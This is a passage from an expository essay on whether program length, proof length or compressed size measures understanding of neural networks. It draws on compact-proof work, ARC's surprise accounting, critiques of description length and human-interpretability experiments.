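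However, the guarantee weakens as the proofs get shorter. In the last row, it weakens even though the whole proof is not noticeably shorter. Gross and colleagues still had to multiply out the matrices in the part of the network that copies the number, because they found no way to bound that part with less computation. They suggest that they could not shorten this step of the proof because they did not understand that part of the network well enough.

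Researchers tested the link between length and understanding by counting the "unexplained dimensions" of each proof, which are the free parameters left if the explanation is right. The proof that runs every input leaves about a billion unexplained dimensions, while the one that uses combinations of three numbers leaves about 16,000. Shorter proofs generally left fewer. Some of this correlation must be built in, because a proof has to check by calculation whatever the explanation leaves open, and this makes it longer.

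A comparison between proofs of equal length is more informative. Some of the proofs treat the attention matrix as if it had rank one, which means that a single column and a single row of numbers determine the whole matrix. The matrix is close to rank one in all 151 networks, but closer in some than in others. The guarantee tended to be stronger where the matrix was closer to rank one, although this accounted for at most 41% of the variation. We therefore learn little from a proof's length unless we also know how much the proof guarantees. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

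### Why small errors add up

The rank-one description of attention is very accurate. The main pattern in the matrix is about 600 times as strong as the next one, and Gross says that removing everything else probably makes the network slightly better. But the rest of the matrix isn't exactly zero, so a proof has to show that it does no harm.

The attention matrix is the product of four smaller matrices. If researchers multiply them first and then measure the leftover error, it is small. To shorten the proof, they would have to simplify each matrix separately and calculate a limit on how badly the leftover errors could combine. This limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless.

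Multiplying two matrices in this network means adding 32 products for each entry of the result. If the entries are random and equal to 1 or −1, most of the sum cancels, leaving a typical value of about 5.7, the square root of 32. In the worst case, nothing cancels and the sum is 32. After three such multiplications, the typical value is about 181, while the worst case is 32,768, about 181 times as large. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up.

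Filan asks what is wrong with multiplying the matrices, which takes much less computation than running every input. Gross agrees that it isn't too bad here. But most networks have nonlinear steps between the matrices, and a proof then has to account for all the ways those steps could interact, which can take as long as running every input. Gross mentions projects that retrain networks to suppress the noise, which would make it easier to prove things about them. He also likes Filan's suggestion of checking a random sample of the entries, though this would give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

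### Proofs about networks with nonlinear steps

Networks that do modular addition were a natural next test because their nonlinear part, the MLP, was unexplained. Yip and colleagues studied networks that add modulo 59 and have 512 neurons in the MLP. These networks use a variant of the sine-and-cosine method in which attention averages the two inputs instead of combining them selectively. The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction of half the sum of their angles, so the MLP has to double the angle k(a+b)/2 to get k(a+b). Earlier researchers had tried every input to confirm that it does.

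Yip and colleagues found out how. Each neuron responds mostly to one frequency. It compares the incoming angle with an angle of its own, φ, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It then passes its output on to the possible answers according to the angle 2φ. If there were infinitely many neurons, with every value of φ, their combined effect would be an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

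The integral runs over a full circle, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is the score that the sine-and-cosine method needs for each candidate answer c. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the area under this curve with rectangles, one for each neuron. In the paper's main network, the spacing of the angles implies about 116 rectangles for frequency 12.

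This explanation makes a short proof possible, because the error of such an approximation depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve can get. The calculation goes through the 512 neurons once, whereas brute force runs each neuron on all 3,481 inputs. The proof shows that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the average size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. The bound is loose and does not guarantee that any of the network's answers are right, but the earlier account of the MLP provided no bound without brute force.

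The analysis was repeated on 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. Across the frequencies used by those 100 networks, the approximation was accurate to within 10% in 82% of cases. In those cases, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a bound that does not use the explanation.

Examining the MLP also revealed a mechanism that the earlier account had missed. Averaging two points on opposite sides of a circle gives its centre, so the method should fail when the two inputs are nearly opposite, but the network's output scores did not show this weakness. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons have a second, weaker response at twice their main frequency, which adds to the score of the correct answer in just those cases.

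Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the same standard in 2024 to group operations, a family of problems that includes modular addition. For networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, their proof was about three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the explanations in earlier papers. That failure is probably the best argument for testing explanations with proofs, since the earlier ones had looked convincing to the people who wrote them.

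### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, funded the work on compact proofs but doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC argues that proofs are too strict because they must account for every way in which parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the network's behaviour. Proving that something has no structure is very hard. For example, mathematicians cannot prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although they expect this because the digits look random.

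ARC proposes to accept that kind of reasoning. In what it calls a heuristic explanation, you assume that the only structure is what someone has pointed out, and make the best estimate on that basis. The estimate can change if someone later points out more structure. ARC made such an estimate for the network that finds the largest of four numbers. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees from the proofs, because ARC approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst, but it comes with no guarantee.

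ARC measures the quality of such an explanation by surprise accounting, which asks how surprising a fact still is once we have the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Surprise accounting adds two terms, both in bits. The first counts everything in the explanation that could have turned out otherwise. The second is −log₂ of the probability that the explanation gives to the fact. The sum has the same form as the two-part MDL sum, but MDL would count the bits needed to write down a network's outputs, while surprise accounting counts the bits needed to see why the network has some property.

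ARC's example is a circuit with 8 true-or-false inputs and 15 gates that compute AND or OR, with NOT gates on some of the connections. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE seem equally likely for each output, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit but reduces the surprise to 0.415 bits per output, so the new total is about 107 bits.

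The bottom half of the circuit mirrors the top half. Wherever one has an AND, the other has an OR, and the NOT gates also follow a fixed pattern. By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of the two outputs is always true. It takes 1 bit to check the last gate, 15 to check the pattern of NOT gates and 7 to check the pairs of ANDs and ORs. This leaves no uncertainty about the output, so the total is 23 bits.

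The one-word program "TRUE" also reproduces the output perfectly but, like "(a+b)%113", leaves out the mechanism. If the layout of the connections is known, writing down the circuit takes 45 bits, one for each gate and one for each place where a NOT could go. That is more than the 23 bits of the explanation, and someone who has only those 45 bits still doesn't know that the output is always TRUE.

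### A network with ten weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, applies surprise accounting to tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The networks it discusses in most detail take in a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second-largest. ARC counts something as an explanation only if it leads to a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, meaning one deduced from the network's structure instead of from a sample of its answers.

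The smallest of these networks has ten weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It gets about one input in 13,000 wrong. ARC built a version by hand that is never wrong, and all its weights are 1 or −1, which makes the method easy to see. Its two neurons output zero whenever their result would be negative. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number. After the second, they hold 5 − 3 = 2 and 0, because 3 − 5 is negative. The output scores are then 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network picks the first, where the smaller number is.

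The trained network is similar but less tidy. The difference between its two output scores is always a multiple of one number minus a multiple of the other. These multiples, or coefficients, depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls into. ARC's explanation consists of these checks:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between the neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
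| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients are equal to within 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

In the first four regions, the larger coefficient always leads to the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients are so nearly equal that the network goes wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same. ARC calculates that the error rate should therefore be 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, which is close to the measured rate. The accuracy is then no longer surprising, so the total is 40 bits, compared with 320 bits for storing the ten weights at 32 bits each.

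The explanation takes only 40 bits mainly because it doesn't need the exact value of any weight. It would work equally well for any other network that passed the same checks. It explains why the network is accurate, but 40 bits would not be enough to rebuild the network.

### When is an explanation complete?

ARC regards a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Training searches for weights that work, and the rarer such weights are, the more bits of optimisation it takes to find them. If an explanation needs more bits than that, some of the things it treats as coincidences probably have an undiscovered common cause.

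Nobody has measured the bits of optimisation for the ten-weight network. ARC says only that 40 is plausible, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal in two regions. Training cannot put more bits into a network than its weights can hold, so an explanation of this network that took more than 320 bits could not be complete. Stored size is therefore still useful as a standard for judging explanations, even though it does not measure understanding.

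The number of weights in a network also limits how short a proof can be, because a proof that uses all the weights has to read each one at least once. Gross and his colleagues therefore regard a length proportional to the number of weights as the best they can hope for. For networks that find the largest of four numbers, the shortest useful proofs took about two million operations, or roughly 250 per weight.

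The upper limit matters more as networks get deeper. ARC went through the regions of the ten-weight network one by one, which took little reasoning because there were only six. In deeper networks, the number of regions grows exponentially, and checking them all would soon take far more bits than storing the weights. For a network with 32 weights and an accuracy of 98.5%, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but it is less sure than it is about the smaller one.

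### A network with 432 weights

The next network that ARC studied in depth takes ten numbers as input, has 16 neurons and 432 weights, and is right 95.3% of the time. It takes up about 1.7 kilobytes at 32 bits a weight, the same as 300 words of plain text. Despite substantial effort, ARC does not fully understand it.

Some parts of the trained network are clear. One neuron tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent one, and others do the same but leave out a different recent number. These values are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only when that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. It has 22 neurons and 726 weights, so it is larger than the trained network, but it is much better understood. Its compressed size may well be smaller,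 since a person chose the weights.

But ARC could explain only five of the trained network's 16 neurons in this way. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and the small errors in each approximation matter more for the more complicated neurons. ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well.

Readers of the post have since extended the analysis. One described four of the neurons with a formula that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network gets every answer right when all inputs except the two largest are set to zero, and that removing almost any neuron seriously harms its performance. These findings came mostly from watching the network run, and someone replied asking for an argument that starts from the weights. A later commenter broke the computation into linear steps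 that depend on which neurons are active, but wasn't sure this was what ARC wanted. None of this work is the full explanation that ARC asked for.

ARC has also set an easier target, which is to estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network as well as random sampling does for the same amount of computation. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points, and sampling requires no knowledge of the network. ARC says that matching this with a mechanistic estimate would be a major research breakthrough. Since the network takes up only 1.7 kilobytes, this is strong evidence that a small stored size doesn't make a network easy to explain. It is weaker evidence about understanding in the everyday sense, because few people would require an explanation to predict a network's accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point.

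### Short programs with long running times

A network's training script can be much smaller than its weights and still not explain how the network works. The weights of the network that adds modulo 113 take up about 900 kilobytes. The script that trains it could fit in a few kilobytes, not counting standard software, and would produce exactly those weights on hardware that always rounds in the same way. The script therefore describes the network exactly, but it contains nothing about the sines and cosines the network uses. To find them, someone has to run the script and then study the trained network.

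In the 1980s, Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist at IBM, proposed a measure that takes running time into account. The logical depth of a string is the time it takes to produce the string from its shortest program, or from one that is nearly as short. A long run of repeated symbols is shallow because a short program can print it quickly. Random coin tosses are also shallow because their shortest program just lists them. Deep objects, such as trained networks, have short programs that take a long time to run. Depth doesn't measure whether anyone has understood an object, and like Kolmogorov complexity, it can't be computed in general.

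Epiplexity, which Marc Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026, limits the observer's computing time instead. It uses the two-part MDL sum but allows only programs that run within the limit. The length of the best such program is the epiplexity of the data, or how much structure an observer with that much time can find in it. The second part of the sum counts as randomness. The output of a good encryption program has a short description for someone with unlimited time, but an observer with an ordinary computer would find almost no structure in it. Epiplexity is still the length of a program, though, and someone who has that program may not understand how it works.

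Even a very small program can be too hard for anyone to figure out. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. Researchers have found one, nicknamed Antihydra, that has only 12 rules. At 5 bits a rule, it takes 60 bits to write down, fewer than the text "(a+b)%113". Whether it ever stops depends on a sequence that starts at 8 and grows by half at each step, rounded down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. The machine stops if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, the machine will almost certainly never stop, but nobody has proved that it won't.

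ARC wants heuristic explanations for cases like this. It gives the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a similar sequence, as an example of something that seems to be true only because there is no structure to make it false. The heuristic argument about Antihydra takes two sentences, while a proof might be extremely long or might not exist. So the length of the reasoning also depends on how strict we require it to be. Gross requires a proof and gets guarantees that are often far too low, while ARC accepts a good estimate that could be wrong.

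### Describing the parameters or describing the computation

The same question about which length to measure arises in Bushnaq's later research. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, and look for the few that matter on each input. They describe what the model does on an input by listing those subcomponents and the numbers in them. This list is closer to the record of a computation than to a list of all the weights, because it leaves out whatever the model doesn't use on that input.

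But they say that they ultimately want a short description of the computation itself, including the nonlinear steps, and that the length of the parameters used is "merely a proxy measure" for this. Yip and colleagues make a comparison that shows how the two can differ. Ten 100-by-100 matrices applied one after another contain 100,000 weights. If nothing happens between them, they are equivalent to a single matrix of 10,000 numbers, which fully describes what they do. If a ReLU follows each one, they generally can't be merged, and the description has to account for the many combinations of neurons that may be on or off. The parameters in use could be the same in both cases, and equally long to write down.

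Bushnaq and colleagues encourage simplicity by requiring each subcomponent to have rank one and by penalising subcomponents that are active too often. They have no reason to think these are the best choices, and they describe finding a general measure of the simplicity of a subcomponent's computation as an open problem. Proof length and surprise accounting do measure reasoning about computation, but researchers have so far made them work only on networks far smaller than the 67-million-parameter network that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

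## The case that size cannot stand in for meaning

Some critics argue that counting the bits in a program or the steps in a proof cannot capture what the parts of a network mean. Some point to networks that researchers can describe completely but do not understand. Others point out that a description's length depends on the language it is written in, or doubt that large networks have short descriptions at all.

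### Complete descriptions without understanding

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs. After training, the network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers have the code and the weights, know every elementary operation, and can inspect any value the network computes. Yet they cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and operations.

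The code is compact, and Lillicrap and Kording think people understand it well enough to teach it to students and adapt it to train networks for other problems. But it does not fully describe the trained network, because most of the information in the weights came from the training images. The weights describe the network fully but are far from compact. So neither is an example of a complete and compact description that leaves people without understanding. The training script for modular addition is a better example, because it can generate its own training data and so determines the whole network, but does not show the sines and cosines the network uses.

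Lillicrap and Kording also discuss attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. At the time, researchers could not easily get below about 100,000 parameters, and nobody could understand the results. The same was true of the much simpler networks that recognise handwritten digits. Someone who favours shorter programs could reply that 100,000 numbers are still far too many for a person to follow, so the networks needed more compression. Lillicrap and Kording might partly agree, since they write that compactness has so far been necessary for meaningful understanding, and their examples count only against the idea that it is sufficient.

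They also suggest a demanding test of understanding. People who understood these networks might have a language for writing a powerful image-recognition or Go-playing network directly, without training it. ARC has done something like this for the much easier problem of finding the second-largest of ten numbers, and its hand-built network is larger than the trained one.

### Descriptions without meanings

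Lee Sharkey, who worked with Ayonrinde on description length for SAEs, accepts that length leaves out meaning. In an online discussion, he distinguishes, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do, between the mathematical description of a network and the semantic description, which gives the meaning of its parts. He revised one of his own comments, replacing "explanation" with "description", because he thinks an explanation needs both kinds of description.

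An SAE provides only the mathematical part, because the numbers that identify its latents are just labels. Suppose someone names each of the 25,000 latents in the GPT-2 SAE and then shuffles the names. The list of names and the messages that describe the activations stay the same length, but almost every name is now wrong.

MDL can detect shuffled names if the names are used to predict activations. Someone who reads that latent 907 stands for "animal" can guess that it will be active in a sentence about dogs. Such guesses reduce the number of bits needed to describe the activations only if the names are right. But the reader must already know what an animal is, and the bit count does not include that knowledge.

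Sharkey had argued that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons, which researchers call superposition. Sharkey concluded that we have to describe what the network does on a dataset, and that such a description can be a compression even if it is larger than the network. Another researcher in the discussion asked exactly what Sharkey was measuring, and objected that training a smaller model would also shorten the description. Sharkey replied that a smaller network that performed equally well would presumably have to pack its features more tightly, and the description of what it did on the data would be about as long.

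The questioner then tried several definitions of length. If any program that approximately reproduces the network's behaviour on the data counts as an explanation, some are probably much shorter than an SAE. If length means the number of connections in an arithmetic circuit, SAEs might have some advantage, but the questioner doubted that they would be shorter than even the original network.

Sharkey and the questioner agreed on a rough procedure: divide the network into parts, list the parts that are active on each input, and compress the lists. But the questioner thought that "parts", "active" and "compress" all lacked a clear definition, and that much of the result depended on the choice of parts. One of Sharkey's examples supports this. We can describe the same network by its neurons or by the regions of input space in which it behaves linearly, and there are exponentially more regions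 than neurons. Sharkey said he had no good formal definition to offer.

### A language in which the odd rule is shorter

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that the same evidence can support very different predictions. In a simplified version, a tile is grue if it is green and photographed by day, or blue and photographed by night. Suppose researchers test a network on 1,000 daytime photographs of green and blue tiles, and it accepts exactly the green ones. Its rule could be "accept green tiles" or "accept grue tiles", because the two rules differ only for photographs taken at night.

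Imagine two languages with eight symbols each, so that every symbol takes 3 bits. One has a symbol for "green" and the other has a symbol for "grue". Both have "day" and "=", which means the statements on either side are both true or both false.

| Rule | In the language with "green" | In the language with "grue" |
|---|---|---|
| Accept green tiles | green (3 bits) | grue = day (9 bits) |
| Accept grue tiles | green = day (9 bits) | grue (3 bits) |

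Both rules fit all 1,000 photographs, so L(D|H) is zero for both. MDL therefore selects "green" in one language and "grue" in the other. We can't tell from the lengths which language is strange. "Grue" seems contrived to us because we define it in terms of "green" and "day", but someone who grew up with "grue" would have to define "green" in terms of "grue" and "day".

More data can outweigh the effect of the language. Suppose the researchers add one photograph taken at night, and the network accepts a green tile. The grue rule now needs an exception, and locating it among the 1,001 photographs takes about 10 bits, more than the 6 bits the rule saved. The choice of language therefore matters most for untested cases, which are often the ones people want explained.

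A defender of description length can also reply that the invariance theorem limits how much the language matters. In the language with "grue", anyone can define a spare symbol for "green" as "grue = day". If the spare symbol and the sign for "is defined as" are among the language's eight symbols, the definition has five symbols and takes 15 bits. After that, "green" takes 3 bits in either language. If a rulebook mentions "green" 1,000 times, the mentions take 3,000 bits in either language, and the language with "grue" needs 15 more for the definition.

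But a limit of 15 bits does not help when the rules are only 3 and 9 bits long. If the length of a description never differs by more than c bits between two languages, the shorter of two descriptions in one language is certain to be shorter in the other only if it is shorter by more than 2c bits. Here the difference would have to be more than 30 bits, which is longer than either rule.

The explanations people want to read are also short. "(a+b)%113" and the sine-and-cosine account are far shorter than the interpreter for an ordinary programming language. The constant also depends on which languages we compare, so it can be as large as we like. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the whole network that adds modulo 113.

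A sensible way to exclude such languages is to allow only words that people already know, but this means choosing the language by what its words mean to people before measuring any lengths. Gauderis and colleagues try to account for this dependence on meaning in their interpretation complexity, but they have no way to measure it in bits.

The choice of vocabulary also matters in practice. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, built models that first translate an input into familiar concepts, such as the angle of a pendulum, and then use a formula to calculate the answer from those concepts. A computer search finds the formula, and the user decides which operations it may contain. One task was to work out a pendulum's horizontal position from an image:

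| Operations allowed | Average number of symbols in the formula | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| + and − | 3 | 3.80 |
| +, − and × | 19.3 | 2.12 |
| These and others, including sine | 6 | 0.46 |

With sine available, the search found 8 × sin(θ) + 10, where θ is the angle. With only +, − and ×, the formulas were about three times as long on average and less accurate, although the results varied a lot between runs. On a set of arithmetic word problems, which don't need sines, adding sine and the other operations to +, − and × left the length unchanged at 24 symbols.

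De Santis and colleagues say that a compact formula is not enough if it contains symbols the user doesn't understand. A student who has never learned trigonometry might get more from the 19-symbol formula than from the 6-symbol one. The study did not test this, because its users were simulated.

### Is there a short description to find?

The objection from language is about which of a network's short descriptions to prefer, which assumes that it has some. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, gives a reason to doubt that most programs have any. Seiller defines an algorithm as a finite diagram of states connected by arrows, with an operation on each arrow. An algorithm is succinct if its size, as a fraction of the size of the program that implements it, tends to zero as programs get larger. Seiller shows that the proportion of programs of size n with a succinct algorithm tends to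 zero as n grows.

This follows because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ descriptions of 900 bits or less. If each description produces one program, fewer than one in 2⁹⁹ of these programs has a description at least 10% shorter than the program.

The count works only if each description produces only one program. By Seiller's basic definition, a program implements an algorithm if we can build the program by replacing each operation in the diagram with a suitable piece of code. Taken literally, this makes "compute the output" a one-step algorithm for every program, because the piece of code can be the whole program. The count therefore needs a fixed procedure for turning algorithms into programs, which Seiller assumes when relating the definition to Kolmogorov complexity. Choosing that procedure is much like choosing a language, so the previous objection still applies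 to this result.

Seiller concludes that we should not expect networks with generic weights to have succinct algorithms. But trained networks do not have generic weights, because training selects weights that do well on a task, and Seiller leaves open whether these networks have succinct algorithms that people could recover.

The network that adds modulo 113 is not typical. Its training script is far smaller than its weights, and by the same count almost no other setting of the weights has such a short description. So the theorem does not rule out a succinct algorithm for this network. But the script doesn't explain how the network works, so showing that a network is compressible doesn't show that it has an algorithm people can read.

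Lillicrap and Kording have a different reason for doubt, specific to trained networks. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games, and people have largely failed to distil good play into instruction books. However many rules a book contains, adding the ones it leaves out would still improve a player's game considerably. A network that plays Go well has to reflect this complexity.

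They expect the same of networks that deal with the everyday world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and nobody could deduce these facts from a general principle. A network that has learned many such facts has to store them somehow.

This argument is more convincing for facts than for methods. If a network looked up all its facts in the same way, the method could have a short description. The complete description would still be long, but much of it would be a list of facts that anyone could read. Someone who judged the explanation by its total size would underestimate how well people understood the network.

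### Experiments on readers

All these arguments rely on assumptions about what people find easy to understand, and researchers have tested some of those assumptions. The main experiments on explanation length used short rules and simple formulas instead of circuits or SAEs, so they apply to neural networks only by analogy.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote sets of rules that supposedly came from a machine learning system. The rules recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether it would still be right if one fact changed. The researchers recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those they excluded had failed the practice questions.

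They measured how much longer people took to reach a correct answer when the explanation became more complex:

| What the researchers added | Extra time, meals | Extra time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in the output of each line | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

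A new concept took readers about as much time as five or six extra lines. The effect of concepts was statistically significant for both meals and medicines. The effects of lines and terms were significant for only one of the two, and repetition had no significant effect for either. A measure that counts only words or lines would miss most of this difference. But participants had to use every concept to reach the answer, while they could skip lines that didn't apply. Some of the extra time must have been spent on more reasoning, so the result also fits the view that the length of the reasoning is what matters.

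Defining a concept once and reusing its name is a basic way to compress a text, but it also slowed participants down. They took 8 to 13 seconds longer when each concept was defined on a separate line and then referred to by name than when it was written out wherever it was needed. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the explanation harder to scan. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, possibly because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

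*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could predict a model's output and notice its mistakes. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of each apartment's features. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The two versions made the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments, so any difference in how people judged those apartments came from how the researchers presented the model.

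In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. This supports the view that shorter is better, at least for predicting outputs. People who saw all the weights of the eight-feature model, a formula of nine numbers, did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, but it suggests that a complete and accurate description of the formula was less useful for prediction than no description.

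Seeing the weights did not help people notice mistakes, however short the formula was. The model overpriced one of the apartments, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw the weights corrected this error less than people who did not see them. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, had the same result.

The researchers think the extra information distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. So whether a short explanation helps people catch errors seems to depend partly on how and when they see it.

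*Rules or Weights?* (2026) looks at a property of explanations other than size, namely whether they use rules or weighted formulas. It notes that earlier experiments disagree about which helps people more. It compares the two, and a hybrid of both, in 27,600 trials in which 340 people predicted an AI system's outputs about wine quality or whether mushrooms were edible.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people predicted a model's classifications from explanations that marked the important parts of each input. People predicted less accurately when the explanations were moderately less correct, but further errors made little difference. Even fully correct explanations did not guarantee good predictions. The experiment used artificial data and explanations to control exactly how correct each explanation was, but real explanations may go wrong in other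 ways.

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested how well people can predict the behavior of programs of very different sizes. Each of the 1,250 participants saw political social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without being told how it worked. After practicing with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

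The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm met three conditions: it followed a concept that came to mind easily, the concept was a single one or a few that people think of as one, and the algorithm applied it as a person would. Participants were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the others. Program size was a poor guide to how well people did. When GPT-4o, a large language model, ranked the posts by writing quality, people predicted the order correctly at least about 80% of the time. When the algorithm counted first-person pronouns, which takes a few lines of code, they were right no more than about 60% of the time.

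This is strong evidence that a program's stored size does not determine how well people can predict its output after seeing examples. It is weaker evidence about the length of explanations, because participants were not given explanations. Those who worked out what their algorithm was doing predicted 97.5% of the rankings, so people told to count first-person pronouns would probably have done very well. "Writing quality" is also a short description for anyone who already has the concept. The results are therefore compatible with a measure of length that counts familiar concepts, but not with one that counts bits of code.

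## Does a smaller program predict a network's behaviour better?

The idea that small programs predict better can mean that networks that compress well answer new questions more accurately, or that a short replacement for a network helps someone predict what the network will do. A network that answers 0 to every question compresses to almost nothing and is easy to predict, but it is nearly always wrong. ARC's network with 432 weights is usually right, but nobody has found a short account of it that predicts its accuracy well.

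### The local learning coefficient

Evidence for the first claim comes partly from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Training leaves a network's weights near a local minimum of the loss. Some volume of weight settings around that point raises the loss by less than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is called the local learning coefficient. When λ is small, the weights can change a lot without raising the loss much.

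Suppose there are only two weights. If the basin is a round bowl, making ε four times smaller makes the acceptable area four times smaller, so λ is 1. If the basin is a straight valley, in which one weight has no effect, the area only halves, so λ is 1/2. Specifying the weights closely enough takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, so each halving of ε adds one bit in the bowl and half a bit in the valley. For a bowl with d weights, λ is d/2. In a neural network it is usually smaller, because many changes to the weights make no difference.

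Sumio Watanabe, who founded the theory, showed that when a learner averages over all plausible weights, its extra error on new data is about λ/n, where λ is the coefficient and n is the number of training examples. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves a matching result for MDL by constructing a two-part code whose length exceeds the best possible by about λ log n. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights describes their source exactly.

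They then tested whether the coefficient tracks practical compression in Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, in copies saved between steps 2,000 and 90,000 of training. For each copy, they estimated the coefficient and measured how far they could compress the model before its loss rose by 0.5.

| Method | Relation to the coefficient |
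|---|---|
| Rounding the weights, with the range chosen to minimise the loss | Models with a larger coefficient need finer rounding; straight lines fit with R² of at least 0.98 |
| Rounding the weights, with the range set by the largest one | Same direction, but straight lines fit less well |
| Replacing matrices with products of thinner ones | Mostly the same direction, but flat late in the training of the largest model |
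| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Models with a larger coefficient mostly tolerate less noise |
| Adding equally strong noise to every weight | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads at random and retraining | Results too irregular to compare |

Urdshals and colleagues got the R² of 0.98 from straight-line fits that left out some of the saved copies. The coefficient also rises as training goes on, and plotting the required precision against training steps instead of the coefficient gives a very similar graph. Some of the correlation may therefore arise only because both quantities grow during training.

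The estimates are also uncertain. The researchers move the weights at random around their trained values and measure how much the loss rises on average, but the result depends on the settings they choose. Even for models with billions of weights, their estimates are in the hundreds, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. By their formula, a coefficient of 500 in the largest model would mean that each weight needs less than a millionth of a bit, but their rounding method uses at least two bits per weight. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the relationship but not its size.

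None of these experiments tested whether the more compressible models do better on new text. Within a single training run, the less compressible copies probably do better, because later copies are harder to compress and language models normally predict new text better as training continues. This is consistent with Watanabe's result, since λ/n covers only the error from having a limited number of examples. A network with a larger λ can still do better overall if its weights capture more of what there is to learn.

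### Compressed size during grokking

DeMoss and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they measured both compressed size and accuracy on new questions. They trained networks to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113. In networks trained with a penalty on complexity, compressed size rose and then fell as the networks went from memorising to generalising, as described earlier. Networks trained without any penalty also memorised the examples, but they stayed large when compressed and never generalised.

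This supports the first claim for networks that fit their training data equally well. Compressed size alone would not be enough to predict generalisation, because the networks also compressed well before they had memorised anything, when their accuracy was still at chance. The experiments also don't show that becoming smaller caused the networks to generalise, since the penalties could have helped in some other way.

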